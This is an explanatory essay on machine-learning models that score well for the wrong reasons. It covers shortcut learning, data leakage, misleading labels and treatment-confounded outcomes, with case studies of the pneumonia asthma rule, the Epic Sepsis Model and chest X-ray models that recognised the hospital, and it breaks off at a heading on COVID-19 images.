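# When AI Must Be Right for the Right Reasons: Safety-Critical and Scientific Uses

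## What "right for the right reasons" means and why a test score cannot show it

A machine-learning model is right for the right reasons when it gives a correct output because of evidence relevant to the question, so that the output would change if that evidence changed. A model can also be right because it relies on something that merely accompanies the correct answer in the data its developers collected. The difference matters in medicine and transport, where people act on outputs they often cannot check in time, and in science, where they may treat a model's success as evidence about nature.

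### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen, including a veterinarian, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, correctly concluded in September 1904 that nobody was playing tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described how he found out what was happening in *Clever Hans* (English translation 1911).

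Pfungst began with trials in which nobody present knew the answer. When he showed Hans number cards that only the horse could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the card. Pfungst and von Osten also each whispered a number in the horse's ear and asked for the sum, which neither man knew. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

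So the answers came from the questioner. To find out how they reached the horse, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in only 2 of the 35 in which he could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been harder to interpret because in 39 of 108, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of those 39 right, and von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if the horse did not need visual cues.

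Pfungst then watched the questioners. When they asked a question, they bent forward slightly to see the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up by a barely visible amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst tested this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

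Hans scored 98% because a person standing next to him knew the answer. More trials with questioners who knew the answers would have added to his record without showing whether he could read a number.

### Training data, test data and shortcuts

Machine learning works in much the same way. Developers gather examples, such as chest X-rays, and give each one a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to reproduce. They then split the collection at random into training data and test data. They use the training data to set the model's internal numbers, and the test data to check how the finished model does on examples that were not used in training. The random split keeps the comparison fair, but it also carries any oddity of the collection into both parts. If the X-rays of sick patients have a metal marker in the corner, the marker will appear in the test data too.

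Such a marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. At least three features could separate these pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would use shape, but the network used location. It did very well on test pictures with the same layout and fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and location. It is hard to call this an error of learning, because nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

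*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) collects several explanations from earlier work for why models so often learn the shortcut. Training tends to settle on whatever is easier to learn, and it also favours the shortcut when the genuine evidence is noisier. This is a problem in medicine, because early disease on an X-ray is faint and varies from patient to patient, while a metal marker looks the same every time.

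Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez gave the phrase "right for the right reasons" its technical meaning in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and fit what experts in the subject know. In one experiment, they added a small grey square to a corner of images of handwritten digits. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test. With no squares in the images, the same network had reached 96% on the test.

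The researchers let an expert mark the parts of an input that should not matter, then penalised the model during training for any sensitivity to those parts. The penalty uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. They tested the method on tiny coloured images that could be sorted by either of two unrelated rules: whether the four corner pixels matched, or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule on every run. When the researchers penalised sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

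Ross and colleagues' definition relies on experts' knowledge, so it suits a hospital better than a research laboratory, where nobody may know the right reasons yet. Defining "right for the right reasons" by what the output depends on eases that difficulty, though someone must still say which evidence is relevant to the question.

### A worked example

An invented hospital, A, has 1,000 chest images, half of them from patients with a lung disease. Staff use a portable scanner for patients who look very ill and a fixed scanner for everyone else. As a result, 475 of the 500 sick patients have portable images and 475 of the 500 healthy ones have fixed images. Scanner type matches disease status in 950 of the 1,000 images, or 95%.

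How ill a patient looks on arrival is a confounder here: a factor linked to both the input and the outcome, which makes them go together without one explaining the other. Portable scanners do not cause lung disease, and lung disease does not by itself alter the make of the scanner. (Some machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the shortcut itself, a habit that Steinmann and colleagues advise against.)

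A model that ignores the lungs and outputs "disease" for every portable image would be right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. Medical papers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. If we draw one sick and one healthy patient at random from hospital A, the probability that the sick one has a portable image and the healthy one a fixed image is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The probability that both have the same kind of image is 0.095, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95, which would be a respectable result in a medical paper.

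Hospital B uses whichever scanner is free, so 250 of its 500 sick patients have portable images, and so do 250 of its 500 healthy patients. Scanner type therefore matches disease status in 50% of the images, and the same model is now right for 500 of 1,000 patients. It misses half the sick patients, raises a false alarm for half the healthy ones, and has an AUROC of 0.5.

The change from A to B is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it is used on. Running the finished model at B is external validation, which means testing it on data from places or times not used to develop it. For comparison, the table also includes a second model, which bases its answers on the lungs and is right 95% of the time with any scanner.

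| Images | Scanner-reading model | Lung-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, all 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Hospital A, the 50 where scanner and disease disagree | 0% | about 95% |
| Hospital B, all 1,000 | 50% | 95% |

Hospital A already had the evidence in the fifty images in the middle row, but only someone who sorted the results by scanner would have seen it. Pooling data from several hospitals does not automatically separate the results this way. On a test set with 900 images from A and 100 from B, the scanner-reading model would score 90.5%, which few readers would take as a warning.

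### Equal predictions, equal scores

If the agreement at hospital A were 100% instead of 95%, there would be no disagreement on the fifty images. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) work out the consequences with a short argument that can be written in symbols.

Let *y* be the label of an image *x*, *g(x)* the answer that the genuine feature indicates, and *s(x)* the answer that the shortcut indicates. Suppose that *g(x)* = *s(x)* = *y* for every available image. A model that outputs *g(x)* and a model that outputs *s(x)* then give the same answers on all of these images. A test score, whether accuracy or AUROC, depends only on the model's outputs and the labels, so both models get the same score.

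Testing on more populations exposes a shortcut only if the two features stop occurring together in one of them. The model that relies on the shortcut then makes errors, and the problem becomes visible. If the features still occur together, the two models again make the same predictions, and the longer test record is no more informative than the shorter one.

Oh and Jin give patient positioning in COVID-19 X-ray models as an example of a shortcut that could persist. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would expose the shortcut, but if sickness and that posture never occur together, ordinary data collection will not produce one. Someone would have to edit signs of disease into an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. The first requires knowing what the disease looks like and the second requires knowing where the correlation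 fails, and test scores provide neither piece of information.

Perfect agreement is a strong assumption, because real features seldom match in every case. With enough images of the right sort, a careful analyst could usually tell the two models apart. But two models can also reach the same score by failing on different cases, as the first row of the table shows, so comparing only their scores can miss a difference that their individual predictions would reveal. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train many models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on new data. It also concludes that even a high score on new data can be accidental.

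### Looking past the score

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. An older type of classifier and a deep neural network scored almost the same on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. Average precision measures how well a model ranks true cases ahead of false ones.

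The researchers then applied an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. SHAP is a common example. For images, the scores are often shown as a heat map. The neural network's heat map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

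Two further checks confirmed it. An ablation test removes part of the input to see whether the output depends on it. Removing the tag markedly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output and left the network's virtually unchanged. An intervention test changes one chosen feature of the input to see whether the output responds as it should. Pasting the source tag into a picture of a Ferrari should make no difference, but it changed the older classifier's output from "car" to "horse". The tags had been in a standard benchmark for almost a decade without anyone remarking on them.

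Pfungst's use of blinders was an ablation test, and his prolonged stoop was an intervention. With both methods, someone has to guess what to remove or alter, which Steinmann and colleagues note generally takes expertise in the subject. Attribution methods don't require that guess, but the reader must be able to tell a legitimate feature from an illegitimate one, and there can be too many results for a person to check well. The neural network that had looked sensible on horses recognised aeroplanes partly by the strip of padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heat maps by eye and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups.

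### Four kinds of wrong reason

Using a shortcut is the most familiar way for a model to be right for the wrong reason. At least three other problems can have the same effect: test data that leaked into training, a label that doesn't measure what its name suggests, and an outcome that treatment has altered. It helps to distinguish these four problems because a check that catches one can miss the others.

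Leakage is a flaw in the test more than in the model. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, adopts an established definition of leakage, in which the model receives information about the answer that it could not legitimately have at the moment of prediction, and its measured performance rises while its real performance does not. In medicine, this commonly happens when a dataset holds several images per patient. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) explains that, for leukaemia, a random split can put cells from one person into both the training and the test data, and the model can then rely on that person's staining instead of the shape of diseased cells. The remedy is to split the data by patient. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), an audit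 of tissue-slide benchmarks, found that one model was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on leaked cases than on clean ones in every subset large enough to judge.

Some leakage does much less damage. Across 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that the textbook error of fitting a rescaling step to the whole dataset before splitting it barely inflated AUROC. Leakage across time added 0.023 on average where the data drifted, and almost nothing elsewhere.

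This fault is widespread in the sciences. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered surveys from 17 fields in which errors affected 329 papers. By May 2024, the Princeton University web page of the same name listed 648 papers in 30 fields. Their own case study examined civil war prediction, where several prominent papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Some of these papers had filled in missing values using training and test data together, and one had given the model stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Finding these errors required the code and data because they could not be detected from the papers alone.

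A misleading label is harder to notice, because the test data share the fault. Suppose a hospital records "pneumonia" whenever a radiologist's report mentions it, and radiologists miss one case in ten. A model that reproduces the reports perfectly will score 100% and miss the same tenth of patients. It may use real signs of disease in the lungs, but it has learned to predict what radiologists write, which is close to the disease but not the same. External validation at another hospital with the same recording habits will give the same inflated score. Only an independent measurement, such as a laboratory test, can show where the reports differ from the disease.

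The last kind concerns outcomes that someone's actions have already changed. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to set priorities among pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had done well because they had received better care from the start. The model was correct in a sense, since asthmatic patients treated that way do have good outcomes, and new test data from the same hospital would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the prediction to give asthmatic patients lower priority would have removed the care that made it true. Catching this problem requires knowing how the outcomes came about, because a clean data split and accurate labels would not reveal it.

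### Acting on a prediction and learning from it

The harm from relying on such a model depends on how it is used. Suppose a doctor at hospital A uses the scanner-reading model to decide whom to treat. If the hospital buys a new scanner or changes its routine, the model's accuracy could fall from 95% to 50% with no visible sign. Even before that, the model serves the doctor badly. Its output repeats the judgement staff made when they chose each patient's scanner, so a doctor who treats it as a second opinion counts the same opinion twice. The model also labels as healthy all 25 sick patients at hospital A who looked well enough to walk to the fixed scanner, although an X-ray reading could have helped them more than anyone.

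Oh and Jin largely grant that a long enough record of reliability is sufficient assurance for someone who only needs predictions. They deny that it is sufficient for a scientist who examines a successful model to learn how the world works. That scientist usually relies on the model's reliability, meaning that its outputs match what happens, and on the faithfulness of an explanation, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the output. A faithful heat map of the scanner-reading model would show that the output depends on marks left by the scanner, but nothing in the map distinguishes those marks from signs of disease, so the scientist has to know the difference already.

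Oh and Jin argue that better models do not close this gap. They imagine two models that match nature on every possible input, though only the first has internal workings that mirror those of the phenomenon. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who infers nature's workings from the model's would reach a true belief with the first and a false one with the second, on equally good grounds. To tell which kind of model they have, scientists need support from outside it: independent theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. With that support, an explanation of the model can serve as a hypothesis worth testing.

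A political scientist reading the civil-war papers could have taken the reported advantage of complex models as a sign that wars arise from intricate interactions among many causes. The resulting theory would have been based on a fault in the test.

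## Hospital risk scores that learned from what doctors had already done

The model that rated asthma as protective in pneumonia patients came out of a large American research project of the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and re-analyses one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It has 46 features for each patient, from age and medical history to laboratory tests and X-ray findings, but none records the treatment the patient went on to receive.

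The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. They noticed that one rule predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma.

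The rule was true of the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received better care. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A model trained on such records estimates an asthmatic patient's risk of death with the care such patients usually get. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care, but the records contain few such cases because few doctors took the risk of withholding it.

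### What the asthma rule would do in use

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that patients who got intensive care were no sicker on arrival than other patients with the same asthma status. The numbers below are invented.

| Deaths | With intensive care | Without intensive care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
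| Asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| No asthma | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 960 of 8,000 (12%) | 990 of 9,000 (11%) |

Asthma makes death more likely at either level of care. But 90% of the asthmatic patients got intensive care, compared with 11% of the others, so the asthmatic patients had a lower death rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A model trained on data that shows who has asthma but not who got intensive care can learn only the overall death rates in the last column.

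The model's prediction that 7% of asthmatic patients will die holds for new patients as long as the hospital's routine stays the same. Suppose the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The next 1,000 asthmatic patients would go home, and if home is no safer than a hospital bed without intensive care, 250 of them would die instead of 70. After those 180 extra deaths, the hospital's new records would show a death rate of 25%, and a model retrained on them would rate asthma as dangerous.

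Adding a column that records whether each patient received intensive care would solve the problem in this example. It would help less in a real hospital, where doctors pick the sickest patients for intensive care, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make good treatment look harmful. Randomly withholding intensive care from some asthmatic patients would measure the risk without this bias, but Caruana dismissed that as unethical in his talk.

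### Why the more accurate model went unused

The 1990s researchers assumed that if the rule-based method had found the asthma pattern, the neural networks had found it too. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but decided against using one because they could not tell what else needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single number.

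The 2015 re-analysis suggests that they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate score for each feature, plus scores for a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + (terms for pairs)

Here *b* sets the average risk, and each *f* is a curve that a doctor can inspect, redraw or delete. The model rated asthma as protective, as its predecessors had, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. The old rule-based method had produced no rule about chest pain, and AAAS's conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that the 1990s neural network had probably learned this pattern without anyone knowing. The readable additive model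 was at least as accurate as the opaque methods on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.849 for the best of them.

Even when a model's curves are readable, interpreting them takes medical knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows, but a pattern that matched expectations could have gone unnoticed. One curve in the 2015 model gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues inferred that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so the model was using the missing result as a sign of the doctor's impression of the patient.

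In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the model good for a health insurer but said it needed repair before it guided treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. A hospital that plans to change that care has to ask first what care the recorded outcomes already reflect, and whether its decision would take that care away.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

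Doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so an early warning would be valuable. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic medical records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model, a form of logistic regression, turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other record entries, including antibiotics, into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes.

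In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Using only scores from before sepsis began, the researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

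The Michigan researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so there were 38 flagged stays for each patient an alert might have helped. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, recalled a patient with a lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heartbeat set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021).

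Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Wong told MedCity News that Epic used hospital billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis". Another author, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing, one without much clinical meaning.

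Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical, because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. It said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher one. It also argued that the 183 patients were the people the model was meant to find.

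The point about thresholds is a partly valid objection to the alert count, but not to the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. For the 183 patients, the study could show only that an alert would have fired, and nobody knows whether it would have changed their treatment.

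### Scoring the model before the doctor acts

In a hypothetical case, a patient becomes feverish and confused one evening. At 8:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and at 8:10 orders antibiotics. At 8:15 the software recalculates the patient's score with the antibiotics now among the inputs, and the score rises above the alert threshold. At 9:00 a laboratory result shows that the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who later compares the times will find an alert 45 minutes before onset and count it as an early warning, although the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

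*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's performance came from alerts like this. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 (4.9%) of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The most common first order was the lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. For each stay, the researchers used only the highest score up to a chosen moment.

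| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of testing or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Removing only the scores that came after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC to 0.53. In the last row of the table, 5% of alerts were right, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so an alert issued before clinicians acted was about as likely to be right as a random pick.

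Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, but it differs from the leakage that inflates scores in many scientific papers. The antibiotic order is in the record at 8:15, so a search for information from the future would not find this leakage, but the prediction comes too late to be useful. Any hospital that records the times of its orders can check for this by finding the first order that shows suspicion, dropping all later scores and recalculating the AUROC.

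The drop could also have occurred because less information exists early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues examined this possibility in two ways. They grouped the sepsis cases by the number of orders on record, and the model did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. So more than half of the Epic model's loss may have come from predicting earlier, and the rest is consistent with reliance on clinicians' orders. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion and not physiology, but this comparison can't support so strong a conclusion.

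Taking the highest score may also have lowered the early figures. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. If the researchers counted the whole stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high score, which could explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5.

### The second version

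Epic told Becker's Hospital Review in June 2022 that it had changed the model to make it more accurate and its alerts more meaningful. The new version, which reached hospitals later that year, combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

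Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, depending on the site. The new version did well on the timing test that the original had failed at Michigan.

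These figures are not directly comparable to the 0.47 from Kamran and colleagues, who studied only patients admitted to hospital. The newer study includes emergency visits, many by people with minor complaints who soon went home, and a model can easily rank these patients below someone with sepsis. The original model also performed better in this population, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, though the new version outperformed it at every site.

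Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the mix of patients matters. They ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system, without showing clinicians the scores. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, the patients a ward doctor has to tell apart. Excluding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which fits their results for cultures and antibiotics better than their result for lactate. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied,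 the same lactate cut-off reduced the AUROC by at most 0.02, so the new version may depend on clinicians' behaviour more at some hospitals than at others.

The definition of sepsis also limits both studies. Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from records, requires a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though a warning would be most useful in this case. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can help the patient meet the definition, so that the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version went live. Hiding the scores, as Dutta and colleagues did, removes the risk.

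False alarms remain a burden. In the four-system study, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that even such figures make the model look better than it is, because researchers usually judge each stay by its highest score while clinicians have to deal with every alert. They tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals. Using one score per stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

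Part of the difference comes from how the single score was chosen. For patients who developed sepsis, it was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window that nobody can identify until sepsis has occurred. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay, and most of those stays lasted only a few hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Locally trained versions have done better on repeated scoring, with an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, so the result at Tufts may reflect the lack of local training as much as the model itself.

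### Effects on patients

A model that repeats what doctors already suspect could still help if it makes them act faster. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that Epic's earlier model shortened the wait for antibiotics in a randomised study of emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no such improvement. AUROC cannot show whether a model speeds up treatment, because it does not measure how staff respond to the score.

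*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports the most favourable result on patient outcomes. The study compared 86,884 hospital visits before one health system showed clinicians the Epic score with 14,254 visits in the four months afterwards. Because the two groups could differ, the researchers trained models on the earlier visits to estimate what would have happened to the later patients without the score. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.52% compared with 47.04%, which is evidence against the concern that alerts lead to overtreatment.

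The design was not randomised, and the expected figures depend on the accuracy of the models that produced them. Those models were trained on the care the hospitals gave before August 2024, so any other improvement in care since then would be credited to the sepsis score. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Mortality among all inpatients was a third lower than expected, and Kamran and colleagues say sepsis contributes to about one in three US hospital deaths. If better sepsis care explained the whole difference, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death to which sepsis contributed.

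## X-ray models that recognised the scanner or the hospital

Hospital staff decide who gets an X-ray, in which department and on which machine, and those decisions leave traces in the image. A model can use these traces even though an X-ray, unlike the hospital records behind the pneumonia and sepsis scores, doesn't list a doctor's orders. Studies of pneumonia in 2018 and COVID-19 in 2020 measured how much such traces can contribute to a good test score.

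### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt a well-known neural network for reading chest X-rays and tested it on images from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network.

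At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. This was partly because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. It was also partly because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from the written reports was more liberal, and counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Knowing the hospital therefore helped to predict the label.

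The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUROC on images not used in its training.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on the pooled data scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when the researchers tested each hospital separately, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. Its score of 0.931 in the bottom row is higher because the mixed test set is easier. There, AUROC also compares sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came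 from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scores the average of those two figures, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule on the test images and got 0.861.

The network trained on both collections also did best in Indiana, so the additional data may have helped a little, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the difference could be chance. The network's score on the mixed test set was still a poor guide to its performance in Indiana. When set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the mixed test set. A similar setting would have wrongly flagged 77% of such patients in Indiana.

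A network must be able to tell hospitals apart before it can exploit the differences between them. Zech and colleagues trained one to name the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heat maps were often brightest over a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cause may be differences in image processing or compression too subtle for a person to notice.

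This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned how the two hospitals differed, yet it also scored higher on the mixed images than on either hospital's images alone. To test for the shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

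| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, every unbalanced version did worse than the balanced one. A developer choosing among the five networks by internal test score would have picked the one that performed worst elsewhere.

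A network trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network told inpatient images from emergency department images without error in 6,254 tests, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers later found that the images were easy to tell apart because the two departments had bought scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

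Some shortcuts would also work at almost every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects the tube could score well in Indiana, New York and Maryland but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet.

### COVID-19 images from separate collections

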